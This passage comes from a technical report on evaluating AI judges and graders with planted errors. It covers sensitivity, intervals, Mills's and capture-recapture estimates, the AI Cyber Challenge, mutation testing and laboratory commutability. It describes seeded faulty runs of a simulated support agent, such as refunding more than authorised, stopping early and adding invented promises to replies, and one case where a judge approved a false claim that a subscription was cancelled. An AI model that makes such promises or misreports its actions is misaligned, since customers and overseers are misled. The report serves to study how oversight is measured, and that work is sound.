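| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 1.00 |
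| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

In the first four rows, the faulty run and its clean parent had the same reply, so the reply-only judge's 34–76% was the rate at which it flagged those replies whether or not the run was faulty.

That rate depended on the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case on because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to somebody else. A program can plant a wrong refund only where a refund is due, so the refund faults fell among the requests that the judge flagged most often. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the flag rates on these four types fell to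 20–26%, but paired discrimination was still zero.

Sorting the faults by their consequences would not have exposed the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or decision and 45% of the others, so it appeared to be good at catching serious faults. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged clean parents left 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two types of fault that change the reply.

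The judge given every step flagged all 200 faults in the first four rows and none of the 100 correct runs. Part of this success came from the instruction. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only about the reply, its paired discrimination on those faults fell to 0.69. Neither set-up was good at catching invented promises. In one run, the step-checking judge approved a reply saying a subscription had been cancelled, though the records contained no subscription.

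Mohammadi also gave the step-checking prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its sensitivity was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about −0.01. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, was still 0.85. Three quarters of the runs were faulty, so flagging every run would give about the same score. The model named the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged, although its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

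These results cover two small models and one simulated desk. The mixture of faults was also artificial, because when a model ran the desk, an automatic checker found only early stops.

### The code grader's results

Suppose the code team counts flags, and its grader flags 120 of the 150 seeded answers and 15 of the 150 clean parents. Its sensitivity is 0.80, its false-alarm rate is 0.10 and its paired discrimination is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The team can also count the pairs:

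| | Parent flagged | Parent accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeded answer flagged** | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| **Seeded answer accepted** | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| **Total** | 15 | 135 | 150 |

The pairs in which the grader flagged only one version give the same paired discrimination, (106 − 1) / 150 = 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.78. For the 14 pairs in which it flagged both versions, a person should read the grader's comments to see whether it noticed the planted defect.

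The team tested 150 seeds, and a different 150 would have given a slightly different rate. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. With 120 of 150 seeds flagged, the interval is about 73% to 86%. The lower end is the true rate at which the grader would have a 2.5% chance of flagging 120 or more, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of flagging 120 or fewer. For a single kind of defect, say 20 of 25 wrong variables flagged, the interval is about 59% to 93%.

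Even a perfect result has an uncertainty interval. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct at that rate, compared with all of them at a rate of zero.

The team should also report how it treated calls that failed. Fourteen of Song's review sessions crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, eight of them in one set-up. Song first scored them as reviews with no findings and later excluded them. For the weakest reviewer, the choice changed the apparent benefit of withholding the original request from 0.9 points to 3.0. If a failed call lets an answer through in the live system, the team should count that call as an acceptance.

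### How many items to test

To estimate a sensitivity of about *S* to within ±*w* with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *w*².

| Precision wanted | Sensitivity near 50% | Near 80% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |

The formula is less accurate for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%, where the exact interval is safer. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

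These numbers apply to each rate the team wants to report. To measure the catch rate for each of its six kinds of defect to within 5 points, the team would need about 1,500 seeds in total if the grader catches around 80% of each kind. With 25 seeds of each kind, the team can't reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. If the grader caught 20 of 25 wrong variables and 15 of 25 wrong constants, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +45 points.

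The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but errors in the same paper may be easy or hard to find for the same reason, such as how well the grader knows the subject. The 180 machine-learning errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted came from only 15 papers. To account for this, they drew 15 papers at random from this set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the detection rate. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For one version of the coding agent Claude Code, the result was 73.3% ± 8.6 points. Treating all 180 errors as independent would have given ±6.5 points, so the 180 errors gave only as much precision as about 100 independent ones. For GPT-5.5 with the same long instructions, the two methods gave intervals of nearly the same width.

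Rerunning the grader on the same items doesn't solve this, because it reduces only the randomness in the grader's verdicts. Song ran 900 review sessions but based the main statistical tests on 30 observations, one for each piece of work. The code team made only one seed from each parent, so it mostly avoids the problem, unless many of the parents are variations on the same function.

### Easy seeds in a pooled score

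An interval allows for chance, but not for a poor choice of seeds. Suppose 100 of the team's seeds are obvious and 50 are subtle, and the grader catches 95 of the obvious ones and 25 of the subtle ones. Its score is 120 out of 150, or 80%. With 50 obvious and 100 subtle seeds, the same grader would have scored about 65%.

Teo and colleagues used a model to map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network. They then made altered copies of the paper, each with one contradiction, and varied how far the contradiction was from the main claims in the network. Their system's detection rate generally fell as that distance grew, so the overall rate depends partly on how many minor details the model included in the network.

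Easy seeds also make the score look more precise. If the team added 150 defects so glaring that the grader caught them all, the grader's score would rise from 120 of 150 to 270 of 300. Its pooled sensitivity would be 90%, with an interval of 86% to 93%, even though the grader had not improved. Reporting each difficulty level separately prevents this. In the first example, the grader's sensitivity is 95% for obvious defects (interval 89% to 98%) and 50% for subtle ones (interval about 36% to 64%).

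## Estimating how many real errors the grader missed

The code team's grader marked the 1,000 ordinary answers and flagged 170. Reviewers read all 170 and confirmed that 80 are flawed. Nobody has read the 830 answers that the grader accepted, but the team can use the seeds to estimate how many of those are flawed.

### Mills's estimate

The method that Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 assumes that the grader catches the same share of natural errors as of seeded ones. Suppose it finds *s* of *S* seeded defects and *n* of *N* natural errors, where *N* is unknown. Then *n* / *N* = *s* / *S*, so

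*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*.

The grader caught 120 of the 150 seeds, and the team has found 80 flawed answers. It therefore estimates that 80 × 150 / 120 = 100 answers are flawed, which leaves about 20 among the accepted answers.

Chance affects both counts. If *q* is the detection rate on the seeds, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√[*N*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *N*²(1 − *q*)/(*qS*)].

This comes to 6.5 answers, for a 95% interval of about 87 to 113 flawed answers, or 7 to 33 missed.

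That interval is only valid if natural and seeded errors are equally easy to find. If they aren't, the grader finds on average *N* times its natural sensitivity, but the team divides by its seeded sensitivity. So

estimate = true total × natural sensitivity / seeded sensitivity.

If the grader catches only 40% of natural errors, its 80 finds imply 200 flawed answers, of which it missed 120. The team's estimate would still be 100. The 90 false alarms don't reveal the problem either:

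| Natural sensitivity | Flawed answers | Missed | False-alarm rate on the sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 10.0% |
| 60% | 133 | 53 | 10.4% |
| 40% | 200 | 120 | 11.3% |
| 20% | 400 | 320 | 15.0% |

The grader flagged 10% of the clean parents, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 16%, so the team's data fit every row.

The 150 glaring defects would raise the grader's pooled sensitivity to 90% and lower Mills's estimate to 89 flawed answers, only 9 of them missed, even though neither the grader nor the 1,000 answers would have changed.

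### Estimating from unconfirmed flags

Mills's formula requires somebody to check every flag. A team without time for that can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which the previous section applied to the matcher's mistakes. For the grader's own flags, it becomes

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate),

where prevalence is the share of answers that are flawed.

For the team this is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 100 flawed answers, the same as Mills's estimate. Both estimates depend on the same assumption. If the grader's sensitivity to natural errors were 0.40, the prevalence would be 0.07 / 0.30, or about 23%.

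Not checking the flags makes the estimate much less precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that accounts for chance in both the test items and the ordinary ones. The team's interval runs from about 19 to 165 flawed answers. Most of that width comes from the false-alarm rate, which the team measured on only 150 clean parents but has to apply to about 900 sound answers. The paper also gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of test items between sound and seeded ones. By that rule, the team's best split is about 230 sound items and 70 seeded ones, which would make the interval about an eighth narrower. But with only 70 seeded items, the team couldn't learn much about each of the six kinds of error.

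People could instead read 300 of the 1,000 answers, chosen at random, which would estimate the prevalence to within about 3 percentage points without assuming anything about the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* made a similar comparison for seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. With the same number of human labels, using the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than correcting any of the seven judges. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected judge did better. Seeds are most attractive when making them takes much less work than careful reading, as with the team's six rules.

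### Where published corrections get their sensitivity

Recent work on AI judges mostly measures sensitivity on ordinary, human-labelled outputs rather than on seeded errors. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers treated users' votes as the truth. They measured GPT-4.1-mini's error rates on a random 10% of the comparisons and used them to correct its verdicts on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, this brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they assessed. The conditions were favourable because both parts came from the same pool and their errors were equally hard to find.

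The formula requires only that the judge flag the same fraction of flawed items in both sets, and the same fraction of sound items. The share of flawed items can differ, so half of the team's test items can be flawed even though perhaps a tenth of its ordinary answers are. But the estimate will be biased if the seeded errors are easier to find than the ordinary ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several answering models requires the judge to behave the same way with all of them. If a new model starts writing the team's answers, its mistakes may be harder to catch than the old model's.

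Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of the ordering agent's quality gate by checking it against recurring problems confirmed by people who read whole conversations. The gate caught 2 of the 9 problems (22%) in one batch and about 18% across batches. If the gate flags 10% of conversations, a sensitivity of 18–22% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 0–5% imply that 29–56% of conversations are defective. They treat this as only a rough guide because they never measured the false-alarm rate, and because their sensitivity is a share of recurring problems, whereas the flag rate is a share of conversations.

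The formula fails for the batch in which the gate flagged nothing. Its numerator is then zero or negative, so it gives an estimate of zero defects, though the readers had confirmed 23.

It can also fail when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their answers towards it and made the judge look more accurate.

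### Two graders and no seeds

A team can also estimate the number of missed errors without seeds by using two graders. This method, capture–recapture, comes from the same wildlife censuses as Mills's. Suppose grader A finds 30 confirmed errors in a batch and grader B finds 24, with 18 in common. A caught 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A catches 75% of all errors, its 30 finds imply a total of

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

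Together the graders found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. This estimate replaces the seeds with the errors B found. These are natural errors, which removes one objection to Mills's estimate, but they are all errors that an AI grader can find.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs three counts: errors that only the first inspector found, errors that only the second found, and errors that both found. Someone must also check that the reported errors are real. Two graders will often raise different false alarms, and counting these as errors makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

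In a real example from Zhang and colleagues, two human annotators read the same 80 conversations and flagged 15 and 9 as defective, with 8 in common. If every flag was right, the estimate is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. Together, the annotators flagged 16, so they appear to have missed only one. But the counts would be the same if there were ten more defects that neither annotator could see.

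### Graders that miss the same errors

Let *a* and *b* be the two graders' sensitivities and *c* the share of errors that both catch. On average,

estimate = true total × *a* × *b* / *c*.

If the graders err independently, *c* equals *a* × *b* and the estimate is right. If they tend to catch and miss the same errors, *c* is larger than *a* × *b* and the estimate is too low. Suppose the batch in the first example really contains 80 errors, and 40 of them are misread requests that neither grader can detect. The graders still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, so the estimate remains 40.

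AI models share many errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes from being accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

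*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors among judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Suppose the same ratio held for two graders that each catch 920 of 1,000 errors. Independent graders would both miss about 6 of the same errors, but these two would both miss about 49. They would therefore find 951 errors between them, including 889 that both found. Capture–recapture would estimate the total as 920 × 920 / 889, or about 952 errors. That estimate is only 5% too low, but the team would conclude that one error was left when there were 49.

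Choosing graders from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07, so combining the two should suit capture–recapture better, but the small judges were right on only 66% of pairs.

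A low average correlation can also hide a shared weakness. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had chosen the original wrong answer. As they reversed more answers, the majority's verdicts became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

Even judges of different kinds can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a judge of another type. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters disagreed on some items and may have followed unwritten conventions.

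The team can use its seeds to check whether two graders tend to miss the same errors. If each grader misses 30 of the 150 seeds, independent graders should have about 6 misses in common (30 × 30 / 150). If they have 20 in common, the capture–recapture estimate for the ordinary answers is probably too low. An overlap of about 6 would suggest that the graders miss seeds independently, but they could still share a weakness that the seeds don't test.

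### The AI Cyber Challenge

A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides the numbers for a large test of Mills's formula. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software for security flaws that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Mills's formula gives

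18 × 63 / 54 = 21

real flaws, so the systems missed only three. Allowing for chance raises the total to about 25 at most.

This is hard to believe, mainly because many of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' data. The organisers had written most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, and had supplied small test programs through which the systems could trigger them. The researchers found 34 of the 63 flaws with an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The organisers also showed the systems the recent code changes that contained 30 of the flaws, and none of those changes was longer than about 1,400 lines. A real flaw could be anywhere in the code, including places the test programs never reach.

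The organisers made some flaws easy on purpose, to test whether the systems could repair them. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, describes the flaws planted in curl as straightforward and not deeply hidden. Three were similar mistakes in code for invented protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl".

The number of real flaws is also uncertain. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers later reproduced 27 issues, but some of these did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules. Using 25 or 27 instead of 18 still gives only four or five missed flaws, so a better count would not fix the estimate.

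Later finds in curl suggest that the systems missed far more than the three flaws that Mills's formula estimates. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) says that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* then listed 22 more for the release planned for 14 October 2026. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the contest or been outside its rules, but curl was only one of 24 projects in the final, and the estimate of three covers all of them. If the software contained 180 flaws, the systems found 10% of them, and the formula would still estimate a total of 21.

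## Whether artificial test material stands in for the real thing: evidence from software and laboratories

The estimate of three missed flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge could be right only if the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones. Software researchers have tested for decades whether mutants can stand in for real faults, and clinical chemists have a standard test of whether a reference sample behaves like patients' samples.

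### The two assumptions of mutation testing

The first assumption is that competent programmers write code that is close to correct, so small changes to correct code resemble their mistakes. One fault in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) fits this well. A programmer needed the position of the last dot in a name but called `indexOf`, which finds the first dot, instead of `lastIndexOf`. The assumption fails for a programmer who is asked for a median and writes a function that returns the mean. That function may compute the mean correctly, but no small change to a correct median function would produce it.

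*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) called the evidence for this assumption inconclusive. It proposed starting from the corrected code for a real bug and looking for a series of ordinary mutations that together reproduce the bug, even if no single mutation can.

The second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. The two faulty versions of the sensor function `recent_average` illustrate this. A test exposes the wrong divisor only if it uses a list with at least one reading but fewer than *n*. On any such list, the version based on a misreading of the request returns `None` where the user expects a number, so the same test catches both faults, even if the tester never thought of the misreading.

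Another fault that Just and colleagues collected shows the coupling effect failing. A Java mathematics library checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. But 65,536 × 65,536 is 2³², which is too large for a 32-bit integer and wraps round to 0, so the code would treat one of the numbers as zero. Tests with ordinary numbers could detect every common mutant of this line without revealing the overflow.

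Early evidence for the coupling effect came from combining mutants. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites experiments by Offutt in which the vast majority of combined mutants were coupled to simple mutants. But the combined mutants were artificial too, so the experiments couldn't show that real faults behave the same way.

### A test with 357 real faults

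Just and colleagues searched the histories of five Java programs, 321,000 lines in total, for changes that fixed a bug. They started with 1,179 candidates and kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated edits. They also made 230,000 mutants of the fixed code, using the common methods of replacing constants and operators, modifying conditions and deleting statements.

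For each fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If the extra test also killed mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants. This was true of 262 faults (73%). Another 32 (reported as 10%) would have needed a stronger version of an existing mutation operator or a new one, for example one that swaps two arguments of the same type. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63 (reported as 17%).

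| Why no mutation operator would do | Faults |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was wrong, and the developers changed or rewrote it | 37 |
| The program contained extra code that had to be removed | 7 |
| The code called a related but wrong method | 5 |
| The mistake mattered only in a particular context | 4 |
| Overflow, underflow or mishandling of invalid numbers | 4 |
| The code broke a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
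| The fault showed only with one specific value | 3 |

In more than half of these cases, the programmer had the wrong method in mind, much like the model that misread the sensor request.

In the 73% figure, a fault counted as coupled if the extra test killed even one new mutant. When that test ran only code that the other tests had already run, it killed just two new mutants on average, though the researchers had made about 640 mutants per fault. All 357 faults were also ones that developers had found, fixed and written a test for, and faults that nobody has found may be less like mutants.

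Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the faults, only some of these suites detected the fault. They compared the suites' mutation scores (the share of mutants killed), counting only mutants in code that both suites had run. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher scores.

### The dispute over suite size

Larger test suites usually find more real faults and kill more mutants, so the two could be correlated only because both depend on suite size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, tested this with 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew thousands of random suites from a large pool of tests. The correlation between mutation score and detecting the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the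 suites varied in size, but fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 when they were all the same size.

Mutation scores still helped identify better test suites. Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all the suites of that size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

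They also measured how closely each mutant behaved like the real fault, using the tests that fail on each:

similarity = (tests that fail on both) / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the fault).

If four tests fail on a mutant, nine fail on the fault, and three fail on both, the similarity is 3 / √(4 × 9) = 0.5. For about half the faults, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. A mutation score gives every mutant equal weight, so it mostly reflects mutants that are unlike the fault.

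Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, replied that the low correlations were largely a statistical artefact. (Four of the eight authors had worked on the 2014 study.) A suite either detects a fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score can't reach 1. If a share *p* of the suites detect the fault and the scores follow a normal curve, the highest possible correlation is

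*r* = exp(−*z*² / 2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 when 90% do, and 0.27 when 99% do.

Fixing the suite size often pushes *p* towards one of the extremes. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed the fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of missing all 23. The other 91% of suites detect the fault, so the correlation can't exceed about 0.56. Chen and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.31, which fell to 0.12 for the same mutants and fault when the suites were twice as large.

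For a fault that only one test exposed, the correlation instead rose from 0.39 when suite sizes varied to between 0.57 and 0.70 when they were fixed. If size alone had created the correlation, fixing the size should have lowered it here too.

They proposed building test suites the way a developer might, starting with no tests, picking tests at random, and keeping each one only if it kills a new mutant or, in a second version, runs new code. Suites of the same size are then compared. Until the tests had run all the code that the full set could reach, choosing them by the code they ran worked as well as choosing them by mutants, or slightly better, and both beat random choice. After that point, choosing by mutants worked better. The best approach overall was to use code coverage first and then switch to mutants.

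The reply is convincing about the correlations, but it doesn't undermine the other finding, that about 1% of mutants behave much like the real fault, because that measurement doesn't depend on suites of a fixed size. The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest. In both, mutants help developers choose better tests, and neither gives reason to think a suite that kills 80% of mutants will find 80% of real faults.

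### Almost 15 million mutants at Google

Google uses mutants mainly to point out gaps in tests. When a developer submits a change for review, the system mutates the changed lines and shows the developer some of the mutants that the tests failed to kill. The developer can write a test for them or mark them as not useful. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analysed 14.7 million of these mutants from about six years of use in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote when they changed it, and the fewer new mutants survived. There was no such increase in tests for files where developers saw only code coverage.

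To find out whether mutation testing would help with real faults, Petrović and colleagues studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed. They generated nearly 400,000 mutants in the lines affected by the fixes and ran the tests as they stood before and after each fix. For 1,043 bugs (about 70%), at least one mutant survived the old tests but not the new ones. Mutation testing would have shown the developer that gap in the tests when the bug entered the code.

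This is close to the earlier 73%, although these bugs came from private code in four languages. The studies aren't fully independent, because Just and Fraser worked on both and the definition of coupling is much the same. That definition is also generous, because only one mutant had to match and the median fix affected 46.5 lines, which leaves room for many mutants. A developer who saw the matching mutant might have ignored it.

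The researchers read 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. Fourteen needed a stronger mutation operator and 13 needed a new one. The other 23 had no obvious operator, and they included errors in the specification, where the program correctly carried out the wrong plan. If that sample is typical, about 14% of all the bugs are out of reach of mutation (95% range roughly 10% to 19%).

### Mutants written by language models

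Fixed operators make small changes to code, while a language model can make larger ones. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared both on 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as matched if the tests that expose it also detected at least one mutant. In the best set-up, they gave DeepSeek-V3 six examples of real bugs and asked it for one mutant per line.

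| | Major (fixed operators) | PIT (fixed operators) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 20,831 | 340,728 | 33,596 |
| Real bugs matched | 66.9% | 40.1% | 91.1% |
| Average similarity to the bug | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Mutants that fail exactly the same tests as the bug | 9.6% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Mutants that no test detects | 47.9% | 45.9% | 25.1% |
| Mutants that compile | 97% | 100% | 77.6% |

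PIT made ten times as many mutants as the model but matched fewer than half as many bugs, so quantity alone does not explain the model's advantage. The model did better mostly by producing more mutants that partly resembled the bug. An individual mutant from the model was hardly more likely to be an exact stand-in for it. The model's mutants were also more often broken or duplicated, and slightly more often equivalent to the original code.

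Many of the bugs are old and public, so a model might have memorized them. Wang and colleagues therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. GPT-4o, given the same prompt, matched 85% of these bugs and Major matched 56%, compared with 92% and 71% of the older bugs. GPT-4o's lead over Major was wider on the new bugs, so memorization probably doesn't explain it.

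Several members of the group later built a system that looks up similar past bugs and shows them to the model. They also trained models on mutants that had matched real bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), this system matched 92.6% of 1,991 bugs on average. The prompt from the earlier study matched only 57.9%, apparently mostly because the models and bugs were different. A figure like "91% of real bugs" therefore describes one combination of model, prompt and bugs, and a tester can't assume it holds for another.

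Artificial bugs may differ from real ones partly because they are written on request. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs a coding agent writes on purpose lack variety and are usually much simpler than real ones. The researchers also asked agents to add features to existing programs and kept the attempts that broke something. These accidental bugs were the hardest to repair for all three models they tested. In this report's terms, they are natural errors that someone has provoked. They might suit the code team well if its graded answers come from the same model that made the errors.

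Another way to avoid asking a model to invent a bug is to train it on real fixes in reverse. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), this captures real development practice better than prompting a model to damage or rewrite code. Whether model-written bugs look natural is less of a concern, because *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its model-written bugs from natural ones. However, bugs that look equally natural can still differ in how hard they are to find.

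### Commutability

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem with reference samples. A producer may pool serum from many people, freeze-dry it, add preservatives, or raise the level of a substance with material from animals. Any of these can change how an instrument responds to the sample, even if the certified concentration is correct. A reference sample is called commutable between two measurement methods if the methods' results for it have the same relationship as their results for patients' samples.

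The usual test works like this:

1. Collect samples from at least 20 or so patients, covering the range of interest.
2. Measure them all, along with the reference sample, by method A and method B.
3. Plot B against A for the patients and fit a line.
4. Check whether the reference sample falls within the patients' scatter around the line.

With a straight line and *n* patients, the range for the last step is

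predicted value ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²),

where *s* is the typical distance of patients' results from the line, *x* is the reference sample's result by method A, *x̄* is the patients' average by that method, and *t* is about 2.1 for 20 patients.

Suppose method B reads cholesterol 0.30 millimoles per litre higher than method A in patients, with *s* = 0.10. The reference sample reads 5.00 by method A, which is also the patients' average. Method B should then read 5.30, give or take 0.22. If it reads 5.90, the sample isn't commutable. A laboratory that trusted the sample would conclude that method B reads 0.90 too high and subtract that from every result. A patient whose cholesterol is really 5.00 would then get a result of 4.40, which is 0.60 too low, instead of the uncorrected 5.30, which is 0.30 too high.

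The test is practical because it doesn't require knowing the patients' true values, but for the same reason it can't detect an error that both methods share. A sample also passes more easily when the patients' results are widely scattered, so a pass with imprecise methods means little. Commutability also depends on which two methods are compared, so a sample that passes for methods A and B may fail for A and C.

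The same problem can arise within a single method. Laboratories often measure control samples before and after switching reagent batches to check whether results have shifted. If the control isn't commutable between the two batches, its results may shift by a different amount from patients' results. A laboratory that looked only at the control could then correct for a shift that didn't occur in patients' results, or miss one that did.

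The code team could make the same mistake when it updates its grader. If the new version catches 90% of the seeds instead of 80%, its detection of natural errors may have improved by more, by less or not at all.

### Rankings without rates

Both fields use artificial material to compare detectors and find gaps, but neither uses it as a direct measure of the detection rate for real cases. A surviving mutant identifies something the tests don't check, whether or not any programmer would make that mistake. A laboratory whose result for a control sample is far from those of other laboratories using the same method probably has a fault, even if the sample isn't commutable, because any artefact in the sample should affect all of those laboratories about equally.

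Comparisons between different methods are riskier, because the artefact may affect one method and not the other. Organisers of laboratory tests therefore often compare each laboratory only with others that use the same method. The software studies compare test suites, which all work by running the program, and this may partly explain why ranking them by mutants works fairly well.

A small comparison in *DataTrace* (2026) shows that models can keep the same ranking even when their success rates change. It tested three AI models on finding the root cause of faults in data-processing systems. The table shows how often each model's first answer was right.

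| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but that would happen by chance one time in six. There were also only ten real incidents, which each model attempted twice. The planted faults made GPT-5 look much worse than the real incidents did. Planted faults can also make a detector look better than it is. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewing chip designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants.

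## Whether graders that catch seeded errors also catch natural ones

The most direct comparison is to test the same grader on seeded errors and on natural errors, meaning those that arose in ordinary work. The transfer ratio is the grader's sensitivity to natural errors divided by its sensitivity to seeded ones. If the ratio is 1, the grader catches both kinds at the same rate. If it is 0.5, Mills's formula gives half the true number of flawed answers.

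### How large the gap is

Teo and colleagues, most of them at Sakana AI, tested their review system on planted contradictions and on papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error. They first had GPT-4.1 contradict random sentences, but some of these contradictions overturned a claim in the abstract while others only changed a minor setting. They therefore used their map of each paper to choose one point at each distance from the main claims. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the paragraph containing each point to contradict that point. A program inserted each new paragraph into the paper's source and compiled it, producing 1,164 altered papers.

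The system found over 70% of the contradictions of a main claim. On the withdrawn papers, it found 26% of the errors when a similar concern counted as a match and 16% when the review had to give the author's exact reason. The transfer ratio is therefore below 0.4 even with the looser matching.

Some of this gap has causes other than planting. The system was designed for machine-learning papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Many of the withdrawal notes were vague, so the matcher may have rejected some correct criticisms. The system also reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text closely, and in both tests it ran without the component that summarises the rest, so it would probably have missed any error on page 15 of a long proof.

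The drop also varied between systems. Sakana's system found about four times as many contradictions of main claims as the next best system, so none of the others can have found much more than a fifth of them. AgentReview, one of the others, found 18% of the withdrawal errors under the generous matching, so its rate can hardly have dropped.

Mohammadi compared planted and natural errors within a single task, the simulated support desk. After testing judges on edited runs, Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests, and a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, all early stops. The judge that checks every step had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%), but it flagged only 6 of the 13 natural ones (46%, 95% interval 19% to 75%).

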